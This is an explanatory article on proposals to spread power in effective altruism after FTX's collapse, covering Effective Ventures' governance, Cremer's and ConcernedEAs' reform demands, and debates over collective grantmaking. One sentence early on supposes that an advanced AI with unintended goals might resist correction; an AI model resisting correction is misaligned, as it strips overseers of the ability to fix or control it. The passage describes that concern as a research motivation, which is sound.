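# Proposals to decentralize effective altruist leadership after the collapse of FTX

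## How effective altruism was run when FTX collapsed

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can with their money and careers. It took shape around 2011, largely in Oxford, and over the next decade it gained grantmakers, conferences, career advisers and research institutes. One of its biggest donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and a fraud came to light, people inside and outside the movement argued that a small circle held too much power over its money, organizations and priorities, and they proposed ways to spread that power. They sought to change arrangements that had developed piecemeal over eleven years and that many members could not have described.

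### The causes and the money

Members of the movement usually compare problems by asking how much harm each one does, how few people already work on it, and how far extra effort would help. In the early years this led them mainly to global poverty. Later a growing number applied the same test to people not yet born. Their view, called longtermism, is that if future lives count as much as present ones and could vastly outnumber them, human extinction would be worse than almost anything else, and even a small reduction in its probability could outweigh large benefits today. Longtermists came to worry most about advanced AI. A system more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, might resist correction, and very few researchers were working on how to prevent that.

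The main source of money was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), a grantmaker that chiefly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A second large source appeared in February 2022, when Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Foundation, opened a Future Fund for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The safe development of AI was first in the fund's list of interests. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million that year and said its staff thought they could in principle manage $1 billion. The newsletter *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) said this funding would put the fund on a level similar to Open Philanthropy's.

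*FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* (2022) made the rough assumptions that Open Philanthropy would soon give about $1 billion a year, including about $200 million to longtermist causes, and that other donors would give those causes about $40 million more. On these assumptions, the Future Fund's minimum alone would raise longtermist funding by about 40 percent.

By the middle of 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million. The largest category by value was effective altruism itself, with $34 million going to the movement's growth.

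The Future Fund also experimented with spreading out its grant decisions. Its staff wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) that large funders often miss good opportunities, so they wanted to try "a decentralized approach" called regranting, in which a donor gives many individuals their own budgets for making grants. The program began with 21 people and grew to more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, all from the same donor. The fund's staff screened each proposal for possible harms and conflicts of interest. By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, while the fund's own small staff had made 25 grants worth about $73 million, more than half of the total.

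Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth vanished within days in November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022) that the fund would probably fail to honor many grants it had already committed. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The Associated Press put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, finding that he had publicly reassured customers while he spent their deposits on real estate, political contributions and investments. He has since asked the US Supreme Court to review the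 case, as Law360 reported in *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* (2026).

FTX's collapse immediately made effective altruism's funding more concentrated than it had been in the spring. Open Philanthropy was again the only very large funder and, according to a 2023 estimate, supplied around 70 percent of the money for building the movement.

### One charity, a dozen projects and a borrowed name

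Many of the movement's best-known institutions were not separate legal entities. They were projects inside Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of linked charities, one British and one American, that acted as their fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor provides legal status to projects that have not set up their own charity. It holds their bank accounts, employs their staff and does their administration, while each project plans its work under its own director. This lets new projects start quickly and share lawyers and accountants, but it also means that the sponsor is legally responsible for all of them. If a donation to one project is later reclaimed through a bankruptcy court, the claim is against the charity that houses all the others, including those that never dealt with the donor.

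By November 2022 EV housed about a dozen projects, including 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity; Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors; and EA Funds, which makes grants. The two that worked directly on AI were the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses. Not all of the projects considered themselves part of the effective altruism movement.

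The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was another of these projects, and its name caused much confusion. Jeff Kaufman (2022) explained in *CEA Disambiguation* that in 2011 the founders of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted a single legal body to house both organizations, and named it the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement took its name from the charity's. Over time the charity also began to run conferences, support local groups and host an online discussion board, the EA Forum. The team doing this work was also called CEA, so "CEA" could mean either the whole charity or one part of it.

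In September 2022 the British charity renamed itself the Effective Ventures Foundation. The American charity kept the old name, Centre for Effective Altruism, for the time being, and the community team continued as CEA. Giving What We Can's *Announcement* (2022) described CEA as a "separate organisation within EV Foundation". The team ran separately day to day but was not a separate legal entity. When FTX failed eight weeks later, many members still confused the two names.

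The confusion made responsibility hard to trace. One commenter on Kaufman's post argued that the distinctions hardly mattered because there was one board, so a complaint about any project was a complaint about EV. Kaufman disagreed, replying that the head of each project had about as much independence as a chief executive. He gave the example of Wytham Abbey, a manor near Oxford that EV had bought as a venue for workshops. He said that anyone who thought the purchase a waste could blame the trustee who had pushed for it, the other trustees who had agreed to house it, and Open Philanthropy, which had paid, but not the staff of 80,000 Hours, who had no part in it.

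### Trustees with two roles

A charity's board, whose members are called trustees in Britain, has final legal responsibility for the organization. It approves budgets and plans, appoints and dismisses the people in charge, and answers to the regulator if something goes wrong. Trustees must act only in the charity's interests and must manage conflicts of interest, where another job or loyalty could sway their judgment. A trustee with a conflict usually withdraws from the decision, which is called recusal.

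The British Effective Ventures (EV) charity had five trustees in late 2022: William MacAskill, Nick Beckstead, Tasha McCauley, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Claire Zabel. Neither EV charity had a chief executive, so volunteers on the two boards made executive decisions for projects with combined budgets of more than $100 million. The group's only in-house lawyer had started in July.

Two of the five also held positions with the donor. Beckstead, who had earlier made grants at Open Philanthropy, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the movement and was its best-known public advocate, was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which listed both men as advisers. EV also supported Longview as one of its projects, so Beckstead led the foundation that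 made the grant, advised the recipient and sat on the board of the recipient's sponsor.

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the regulator for England and Wales, found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the money EV's British charity received from the FTX Foundation, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. The regulator did criticize the overlap in roles, because it was unclear at any given time whether the two trustees involved were acting for the charity or for the foundation. EV gave trustees no formal training in recognizing conflicts, and it did not require people joining the board to disclose them until October 2022, a month before the collapse.

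Commenters on Kaufman's post disagreed about how much power the five trustees had. One called them the "de facto rulers of almost the whole EA movement". Another found this absurd, since trustees rarely do more than hire and fire. A third worried instead that a board responsible for a dozen autonomous projects could not properly supervise any of them, and that their directors might face less scrutiny than if each project had its own board. The second and third comments fit the known facts better than the first, but the first complaint still has some force, because the power to dismiss directors matters even if trustees never use it, and nobody in the wider movement had elected them.

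### Deference and the unilateralist's curse

Formal authority was only part of how the movement worked. Anyone could start a project and call it effective altruist. Much of the influence of senior figures came from deference, which means acting on someone's judgment because one trusts them, without knowing or checking their reasons. For example, a student defers if they choose a career in AI safety because respected people rank it highly, but couldn't explain the ranking themselves. Some deference is unavoidable, since nobody can investigate every question. But if a few trusted people make a mistake, everyone who relied on them repeats it, and widespread agreement may reflect only a few independent judgments.

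Members also had a theoretical reason to be wary of acting alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes cases in which any one of several well-meaning people can take a step regardless of what the others think. For example, many landowners could have introduced rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin did so in 1859 because he judged that a few would do little harm, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

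The model behind the example is short. Suppose *N* people can each launch a project that is in fact harmful. Each estimates its value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. If *p* is the chance that any one of them wrongly thinks the project good, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

which climbs toward certainty as *N* grows. Let the true value be −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone then goes wrong about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the odds that somebody launches the project are already about even. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The trouble arises because the most optimistic judge decides for all.

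Bostrom and colleagues suggested several remedies. People can pool their information, lower their own estimate of a project's value when they alone favor it, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. Under the last remedy, people defer only in how they act and may still believe that the majority is wrong. In effective altruism, the idea supported a custom of showing plans for major projects to many people first and holding back if most of them thought the project harmful.

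The custom guards against rash projects, but it also gives influence to the people others consult, whether or not they hold any office. Bostrom and colleagues recognized that good projects fail to start when one objector can block them. They also conceded that under a rule of conformity, Daniel Ellsberg apparently should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret record of American policy in Vietnam, because most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. They answered that the right electorate might be wider than the people able to act. The proposals for effective altruism would also differ on who belongs in that electorate.

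### From a donor's fraud to a dispute over leadership

The fraud took place inside Bankman-Fried's companies, and an outside law firm later found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of it. Professional investors, who had far more money at stake and better access to the accounts, missed it too. The fraud is therefore not proof that the movement had the wrong kind of boards.

The argument that followed was mostly about other failures, including a possible misjudgment of Bankman-Fried's character. In the comments on the Future Fund team's resignation statement, Kerry Vaughan alleged that many early employees of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had left together in 2018 after complaints about reckless risks and poor controls on money, and that word of this had circulated among the movement's leaders. Vaughan expressly did not claim that the leaders knew of fraud. Of two former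 employees who replied, one called the account inaccurate, especially about how the departures came about, and the other thought that part was overstated "but not fundamentally inaccurate". The exchange does not establish what any particular leader had heard, but it shows why some members wanted better ways to pass on warnings, especially since Vaughan admitted to having kept quiet until then for fear of making "some powerful enemies in the EA community".

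Failures of governance were easier to document. During 2022 some EV projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. When FTX went bankrupt, EV's British charity held £3.3 million and another $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. Its two trustees with FTX roles had to stay out of every decision about the matter, which left three people to handle the worst crisis in the charity's history. Because the projects shared one legal entity, lawyers' advice to say little about FTX applied to the staff of all of them, just when members of the movement most wanted explanations.

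It is unclear whether a larger number of independent organizations would have fared better. The more organizations that can each accept a dubious donor's money, the more likely it is that one of them will, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. But separate charities would have kept legal and financial damage from spreading between them, and more independent boards might have asked different questions.

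No person or organization was formally in charge of effective altruism when FTX collapsed, and members who asked who should have investigated the movement's second-largest funder found that no one had been given that job. But a few people advised the donors, sat on the boards and had the trust of other members. Because these people had been so wrong about Bankman-Fried, it was natural to ask what else the movement had accepted on their word, including its view of which dangers from AI deserved the most money and talent.

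## The reform demands of Carla Zoe Cremer and "Doing EA Better"

The best-known demands for reform predate the scandal. In December 2021, eleven months before FTX failed, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp posted a long critique of their own field, the study of existential risks to humanity. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

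### Who should choose which risks to take

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. What counts as such a loss depends on what one hopes for. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field's definitions assumed an unusual hope for the future, which they called the techno-utopian approach. They traced it to a strong form of longtermism, combined with the beliefs that humans should move beyond their present biology and that the best world contains the largest total of well-being. Under the field's original definition, a billion peaceful years without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, like extinction. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree.

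In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century and recommended research on making advanced AI safe. Cremer and Kemp thought he should have given more weight to delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Whether someone accepts the danger or prefers a ban can depend on whether they see advanced technology as the goal of humanity's future, and technical expertise alone can't settle that. Cremer and Kemp therefore wanted a wider range of researchers in the field and assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge its policy recommendations. They expected such groups to make fewer mistakes and to block extreme measures taken in the name of survival.

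In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) reported that she and Kemp had taken their paper through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and had lost friends and mentors in the process. She said some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared that offended funders would stop supporting the field's institutes.

Several funders replied in the comments that they would not do this. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted its displeasure did not speak for it, the head of EA Funds invited applications for critical work, and William MacAskill offered to help find money for it. If the funders meant this, the fear was mistaken. But a dominant funder can inspire such fear without doing anything, and here it had led scholars to try to suppress a paper on behalf of donors who had not asked them to.

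Other readers thought the paper deserved some of its bad reviews. One objected that it dismissed the case for speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones, and ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democracy. Another pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the paper presents as arguing for mass surveillance, had proposed it only for a world in which technology makes devastation almost certain, and had discussed its dangers at length. Cremer replied that the paper was closer to a research agenda than a finished case, and that what mattered about Bostrom's article was how readers might use it. The objection about future generations is harder to answer, since people not yet born can't sit in an assembly and living voters may put themselves first.

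The paper had begun as a draft by Kemp and Émile Torres, who became one of longtermism's harshest public critics. One commenter later suggested that this explained why some reviewers had found it hostile. Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, replied that she had rewritten the draft with Kemp after they parted ways with Torres, and that the people whose resistance she described had not known about the earlier version. She added that members had treated her kindly since publication. Cremer and Kemp (2024) later published a version under the original title as a chapter in an academic anthology.

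### Cremer's case for institutions over good intentions

Cremer ended her forum post with a short list of proposed changes, including breaking up the big funding bodies. A researcher asked in the comments how anyone would break them up when most were private foundations, and who "we" meant. He wanted details and reasons for each item before he could support sweeping changes.

Cremer's fuller list, *EA Structural Reforms*, followed as a draft for funders. She separated ideas she was "pretty sure about" from ideas that deserved research first, and wanted someone hired full time to work out the options for the former. She left out her reasons and said she would write them up only if somebody signaled that it was worth her time.

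In February 2022, Cremer spent an hour in William MacAskill's office arguing for her proposed reforms, then emailed his team steps for testing decentralized grantmaking. By her account, he told her that opinion among the leaders varied, and later that he was busy and would pass the email on. She heard nothing more. She noted that, after FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that he had been wrong to give such measures low priority.

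In January 2023 Cremer took the argument to the news site Vox in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Cremer 2023). She blamed the FTX collapse on the movement's reliance on well-meaning individuals, while many critics were blaming longtermism or utilitarianism. Because everyone misjudges people sometimes, she reasoned, an organization should structure its decisions so that opposing biases check each other and bad ideas fail while they are still small. She faulted members for refusing to build an environment "in which they could be wrong safely", not for trusting Bankman-Fried.

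Cremer thought effective altruists needed such limits more than most people because they try to maximize. If someone is slightly wrong about what is good, they do little harm by acting on that belief in moderation, but much more by pursuing it with all the money and talent they can find. Longtermism adds another difficulty because someone who misjudges how an action will affect people in 300 years will never find out.

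This diagnosis is more useful for reform than assigning blame because it holds even if no one was wicked or stupid. But rules also depend on the people who apply them. Cremer acknowledged this with the example of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, which had an extensive system for reporting conflicts of interest that was thoroughly evaded.

### The argument of ConcernedEAs

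On 17 January 2023, about ten members of the movement, most of whom worked on existential risk, posted *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words, on the EA Forum. They signed it "ConcernedEAs" and stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding. They had written most of it before FTX failed.

ConcernedEAs began with how groups come to know things. Effective altruists work hard to improve individual reasoning, for instance by correcting their biases and attaching probabilities to their beliefs. ConcernedEAs argued that a group's judgment also depends on who belongs to it, who has power in it and whether members can speak freely. They drew on collective intelligence research, which studies how well groups solve problems together. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2022) likewise held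 that the outcomes of many dangerous situations hinge on how human groups perform.

The group also argued that effective altruists were too alike. Their typical member, pointedly named Sam, was a white man in his twenties or thirties from a well-off Western family who had studied philosophy, mathematics, economics or computer science at an elite university. They wrote that employers and funders reinforced the pattern by looking for "value-aligned" people. In practice, the term meant accepting a whole set of views, including longtermism and a particular way of thinking about existential risk, and not just wanting to do good.

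Cremer wrote in Vox that in 2019 someone leaked her a draft CEA scheme for scoring people who attended its conferences. Applicants who worked on global poverty or climate change got low scores, while those who worked on AI or directly for the movement's organizations got the highest. The person behind the scheme told her that CEA had dropped it, so it shows what some staff valued at the time, not how CEA selected anyone.

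The third step concerned power. Besides the overlapping boards and the reliance on Open Philanthropy, ConcernedEAs pointed out that many of the most influential members were close friends, housemates or partners. On the EA Forum, some established users' votes counted up to 16 times as much as other people's, and the site hid comments whose scores fell too low.

ConcernedEAs concluded from these premises that members would tend to make the same mistakes and that few people would correct them. They argued that the movement welcomed small technical criticisms but resisted "deep" ones that questioned its basic views or its leaders. Their best example came from a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. One entrant, who used a pseudonym for fear of the consequences, warned about the conflicts of interest that came with money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, but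 won nothing. When a commenter gave further reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, other users heavily downvoted the comment, and the commenter eventually deleted it.

ConcernedEAs applied the same reasoning to AI. Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks went mainly to AI and engineered pandemics, with AI receiving far more. ConcernedEAs argued that with so much uncertainty and expert disagreement, funders should spread their money over more approaches, even if they thought AI was the most likely danger. They didn't claim that the focus on AI was wrong. But they found it suspicious that a movement financed by technology fortunes had settled on a technological danger and rarely supported bans on building the technology.

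### What they wanted changed

ConcernedEAs ended with a very long list of suggestions. They put in italics the ones they had taken or adapted from Cremer, and marked those they were less sure about with asterisks. Some of the main demands from the two lists were these:

| What would change | Demand | Source | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | "EA funding decisions are made collectively" | *EA Structural Reforms* | 5 years |
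| Who decides | Directors no longer make strategic, funding and hiring decisions alone | *EA Structural Reforms* | None |
| Who is heard | "Each user should have equal voting weight" on the EA Forum | *Doing EA Better* | 3 months |
| Who is heard | Conferences or assemblies on reform that any member can attend | *Doing EA Better* | 6 months |
| What is disclosed | "Detailed and comprehensive conflict of interest reporting in grant giving" | *EA Structural Reforms* | None |
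| What is disclosed | Legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers | *EA Structural Reforms* | None |
| Who pays | Each institution should "reduce their reliance on EA funding sources by 50%" | *EA Structural Reforms* | 5 years |
| Who pays | An independently funded foundation investigates the movement | *Doing EA Better*, after Cremer | 12 months |

Some of these demands would be much harder to meet than others. CEA could have changed the forum's voting rules in an afternoon, and a grantmaker could publish its conflicts of interest without giving up any authority. Collective funding would require donors to let others decide how to spend their money, and this proposal caused its own fierce dispute. Cremer also wanted more openness about the leaders' private Coordination Forum and about why CEA accepted or rejected applicants to its main conference.

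### How far the research on groups goes

A standard formula shows why it matters whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose *N* people estimate something, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of their estimates has an error variance of

σ² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

Adding people shrinks only the second term. If *ρ* is 0.5, a hundred people together do about as well as two whose errors are independent. So ConcernedEAs were right that a movement can recruit many clever people and gain little from it.

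The same formula shows that variety can make up for lower ability only up to a point. If ten people have σ = 1 and *ρ* = 0.5, their average has an error variance of 0.55. A more varied group of ten, with σ = 1.5 and *ρ* = 0.1, does better, at 0.43, although each member is less accurate. But if σ for the varied group rises to 2, it does worse, at 0.76. ConcernedEAs gave no estimate of either quantity for effective altruism, so the argument establishes that homogeneity reduces accuracy, but not by how much.

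Cremer and Kemp relied on a stronger result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who modeled people using different rules of thumb to search for the best solution to a problem. A varied team could beat a team of the best individual searchers, because the best ones tended to use similar rules and get stuck in the same places. In the model, every member is competent and can recognize a better solution once someone finds it, but neither is guaranteed in work on existential risk. Two researchers who disagree about how to make AI safe may never learn who was right, as Cremer herself had argued about the far future. The model is a good reason not to pick a team solely by individual talent, but it doesn't prove that a vote would produce a better AI strategy than a panel of specialists.

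ConcernedEAs also pointed to real experiments. Taiwan's government had used an online tool to find agreement on divisive issues, and countries from Ireland to Mongolia had convened assemblies chosen by lot, a method called sortition. Those assemblies drew on whole populations, whereas one drawn from the movement's members would consist mostly of people like Sam, if Sam is typical. It would take power away from the leaders but do little about shared blind spots. Cremer's plan addresses those blind spots better because it gives subject experts a part in every decision and opens some decisions to people outside the movement.

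Both lists also proposed pooling judgments, through votes or assemblies, and adding independent funders. These remedies have different effects. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, four funders who act separately have about even odds of launching a harmful project. If they average their estimates and act together, the odds fall to about 2 percent. But if the project is as good as that one was bad, four separate funders would all reject it less than 0.1 percent of the time, while the pooled group would reject it about 2 percent of the time. Pooling is therefore better for preventing reckless projects, and adding funders is better for getting unpopular research funded. A commenter on Cremer's forum post noted that new funders change little if they all think alike, but that if they disagree too much, some will regularly pay for work that others consider harmful.

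### Whether the reforms would have exposed FTX

ConcernedEAs thought FTX's collapse had greatly strengthened their case. Cremer was more cautious and agreed that it had not proved her measures right. She called them standard protections against misconduct that would reduce, but not eliminate, the risk of many kinds of failure.

The timing suggests that Cremer's reforms would not have prevented the FTX crisis. She met MacAskill nine months before the collapse, and her two most ambitious demands had five-year deadlines. Even if he had agreed immediately, the movement's organizations would still have depended heavily on FTX in November 2022.

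Most of the measures would not have addressed the fraud itself either. Better reporting of conflicts of interest would have disclosed the double roles of MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, but not what FTX was doing with its customers' deposits. Cremer's whistleblower scheme was for members of EA organizations, so it might not have covered the staff who left Bankman-Fried's trading firm in 2018, though it could have helped people at the charities who had heard their complaints. Cremer suggested that collective decisions might have given cautious members a say in whether to take the money. But ordinary forum users had voted down the warning about Bankman-Fried, so a ballot in early 2022 could easily have gone in his favor.

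Some of Cremer's critics pointed out that FTX's own foundation had done more than anyone to decentralize grants, through its regranting program. Cremer agreed and had welcomed the program, though as far as she knew nobody had collected data on how well it worked. The program distributed decisions about how to spend the money, but no regrantor was responsible for asking where it came from. The proposed investigative foundation would have come closest to doing that job, since its staff would have been paid to look for trouble, but they would have had to find what professional investors had missed. The reforms would probably have done more to reduce the damage, by spreading warnings and making charities less dependent on one donor, than to reveal the crime.

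### Bad criticism and unwelcome criticism

Commenters disagreed most persistently about how to tell whether the movement suppresses criticism or just rejects poor arguments. One commenter on Cremer's post argued that funders need not keep paying for weak work just because its conclusions are unorthodox. Another replied that people find it hard to separate the quality of research from whether they agree with it. Both are right, so a funder's sincere promise to welcome criticism doesn't show that it rejects only poor arguments.

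When a reader of "Doing EA Better" questioned whether the movement was hostile to deep criticism, ConcernedEAs answered that there were few examples to cite because frightened people don't publish. That is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test. The two critiques offer mixed evidence, since ConcernedEAs hid their names, while Cremer signed her critique and received offers of support from the people she had been told to fear.

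Other members found the reform list too long to be useful. One of them opened a thread, *Possible Changes to EA* (2023), where readers could vote on each change separately. One entry was a proposal that grant reviewers recuse themselves when a housemate applies. One commenter replied that this probably happened already, and another asked whether it did.

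## The proposal to put grant money under community control

Carla Zoe Cremer's most ambitious demand was that effective altruists make their funding decisions collectively within five years. *EA Structural Reforms* sets out a plan to do this in stages. Funders would start with a "safe cause area", presumably one where a bad grant does little harm, and set up several small pots of money, each distributed by a different collective method. Meanwhile, randomly chosen members would evaluate the decisions of one existing grant committee. Cremer called this an accountability layer but did not say whether the members could overturn a grant.

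Under each method, people would first collect and weigh arguments in public, then vote, either by simple majority or by a system such as quadratic voting. Quadratic voting lets people put extra votes on what they care about most, but each extra vote on an issue uses more of their voting credits than the last. Subject experts would always take part. Depending on the decision, a random sample of members, any members who wished, or people outside the movement would join them.

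ConcernedEAs copied this plan into *Doing EA Better* and went further. They suggested rotating panels and a lottery to distribute part of the money among proposals that had passed a first screening. They also wanted donors to commit much of their wealth to trusts under the movement's control. They did not want every member to vote on every grant, which they said "would be silly". A pilot would need only one willing donor and a little money, but the trusts would require billionaires to give up legal control of their fortunes.

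### Whose money it is

The best-known reply, *The EA community does not own its donors’ money*, appeared on the EA Forum the same month, January 2023. It asked how the reformers expected to get the money. They could try to persuade Dustin Moskovitz to hand Open Philanthropy's budget to a panel of members, which would probably fail. Or the movement's organizations could jointly refuse his grants until he agreed, which would put tens or hundreds of people's livelihoods at risk and give him a reason to fund something else. New donors would see how the movement treated its most generous supporter and stay away.

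Several readers answered that nobody had proposed taking anyone's money. Cremer had written her list for funders, and effective altruists have always told other people how to spend their money better. Another reader saw a difference between persuading a donor to support a cause and giving power to a voting bloc that doesn't have to persuade anyone. But a donor would first have to agree to hold the vote. The risk of driving donors away, though a good argument against a boycott, is a poor argument against a pilot that a donor has chosen to fund.

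Some members claimed partial ownership of the money. One commenter argued that many people had given up high salaries to work on the movement's problems, trusting others to earn the money, and were therefore entitled to a share of it. The commenter thought that even a 70/30 split would shortchange them. Others replied that nobody had ever made such a deal. One pointed out that Moskovitz had made his fortune without the movement's help, whereas effective altruists had helped to set up Bankman-Fried's trading firm. That reasoning would give the movement a stronger claim to Bankman-Fried's fortune, which had just been lost, than to Moskovitz's.

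A broader moral argument is that great wealth comes largely from luck, so the rich have no deep right to it. Alexander Berger, then one of Open Philanthropy's two leaders, replied that the usual case for democracy would give control to a much wider public than a self-selected movement. Another commenter argued that effective altruists have no better claim to decide about bed nets than the Kenyans who sleep under them, but thought members did have a claim to a say in grants that shape the movement itself. Berger found the practical case for involving more decision-makers more persuasive, but thought it supported regranting or forecasting tournaments rather than votes.

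### Who would get a vote

Moskovitz joined the discussion and wrote that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal, partly because he disliked being responsible for so much money. He gave up on it because he could not see how to define the electorate. He had consulted Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who had since started a group that favored sortition. Rosenstein told him that a lottery needs a fixed population, such as the residents of a place or the whole world.

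Effective altruism has no membership list, and its members disagree about whether future people or shrimp should count. Moskovitz thought that anyone drawing up a list would first have to settle such questions, which the voters were supposed to decide. He also feared that outsiders would join just to direct the money, and did not think membership fees would stop them.

ConcernedEAs replied that eligibility could depend on a combination of signs of commitment, such as years of donating, work at one of the movement's organizations or active participation in its conferences. Few people would fake all that for a small chance of sitting on one panel among many. Random selection also makes a takeover unlikely as long as infiltrators are rare. If they make up 10 percent of the eligible population, the chance that they hold a majority on a panel of 12 is about 1 in 20,000. If they make up 30 percent,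 it is about 1 in 25.

An open vote is easier to capture. One reader imagined weighting votes by karma, the points EA Forum users earn from upvotes, and letting users direct $10 for each point. The reader guessed that a bright student could collect 40 to 60 points an hour by pretending to be an effective altruist. The student could then direct $400 to $600 to any eligible cause for each hour of posting.

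Strict entry rules reduce this danger, but Moskovitz noted that they also make the system less democratic and more like an ordinary institution. Another commenter feared that even a small trial would start fights over who to exclude and create an official class of members. A trial can limit these problems by making eligibility apply to a single round.

### Whether voters would choose better grants

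The January post described Open Philanthropy's leaders as much better at choosing grants than almost any other effective altruist, let alone a group chosen by lot. Moskovitz feared that voters would favor popular causes over neglected ones, citing a climate fund that Giving What We Can listed as top-rated. Readers pointed out that the fund was one of 12 with that label and that the label came from professional evaluators. The listing was therefore weak evidence of how members would vote.

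One reader complained that the post had quoted Cremer's headline and left out the role her plan gave to experts. Moskovitz conceded the point but thought the fuller plan looked a lot like existing practice, since Open Philanthropy's staff were subject experts and forum users regularly and harshly criticized their decisions. His comparison leaves out the vote, without which forum critics can embarrass a grantmaker but can't approve a grant it has refused.

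A better defense of collective funding is that it may find projects the existing system misses, even if voters are no wiser than professionals. One commenter wanted to try democratic institutions for this reason, despite expecting them to have even worse flaws than the existing ones. The argument works only if the two systems overlook different projects, which is doubtful if community members are as alike as ConcernedEAs thought.

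ConcernedEAs asked Moskovitz what result would change his mind. He said he would need to expect the chosen grants to be better than Open Philanthropy's own. He did not expect that, so he would not commit large sums in advance. He also asked why a small trial needed his approval. If the idea was good, he argued, its supporters could fund it through other donors, and its grants might later attract Open Philanthropy's money. This was a fair challenge to people who already had donors, but anonymous critics who feared losing their own grants would find it harder to meet.

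### Where each method leaves the veto

"Decentralizing" grants can mean at least four arrangements, which give power to different people.

| Method | Who gains power | Who can still say no |
|---|---|---|
| Vote by members | Active members and organized blocs | Whoever sets the ballot and, unless the result binds, the donor |
| Assembly chosen by lot | Ordinary members, and the experts who brief them | The donor or board, unless the result binds |
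| Regranting | Individuals picked by a fund | The fund, grant by grant, and the donor who refills the budgets |
| Many independent donors | Anyone with money to give | Each donor over their own money, and nobody over all of it |

Only independent donors can remove the central veto without needing anyone's permission. *Moving toward more concrete proposals for reform* recommends that small and medium-sized donors fund work on power and transparency in the movement, because people are bad at judging whether they should give up their own power. The drawbacks of relying on independent donors are that wealthier donors still have more influence and that the unilateralist's curse gets worse.

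A commenter on the January post suggested a compromise based on the donor lottery. In an ordinary donor lottery, people pool their money and a random draw, weighted by contribution, decides who directs the whole pot. Someone who contributes $1,000 of a $100,000 pot has a 1 percent chance of directing all of it. On average they direct $1,000, the same as if they had given alone, so nobody needs to trust the others. However, the largest donors usually win. The commenter proposed giving extra tickets to people who had contributed years of work and having large donors cover the difference.

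### How much the Future Fund's regranters controlled

The FTX Future Fund's regranting program was by far the largest of these experiments, with more than $100 million set aside for a six-month test. Nick Beckstead and his team wrote in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022) that they would "presumptively approve" a regranter's choices after screening them for risks, usually within 72 hours. They paid regranters according to the volume and quality of their grants and gave successful regranters more to spend. More than 60 other people could recommend grants but had no budget, and the team assigned people to the two roles partly at random.

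About a week after FTX collapsed, forum users argued about whether regranting had spread power. One said the fund had so many regranters that it was wrong to claim very few people controlled it. Another answered that regranters had influence but not control, since the fund could veto any grant. A participant without a budget reported that the fund had approved 11 of their 21 recommendations, worth 32 percent of the money they had asked for. People with budgets probably did better. An applicant who had dealt with one regranter thought the regranter was mostly trying to guess what the fund would accept.

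The fund's own figures support both sides. Its staff would not have known about most of the projects without the regranters, so the regranters had real power over which projects were considered. But the staff also estimated that about 80 percent of the money went to grants they would probably have made without any special deference to the regranter. The other 20 percent, about $6 million, is a rough measure of how much the fund gave because it trusted someone else's judgment over its own. It was less than 5 percent of everything the fund had given by then.

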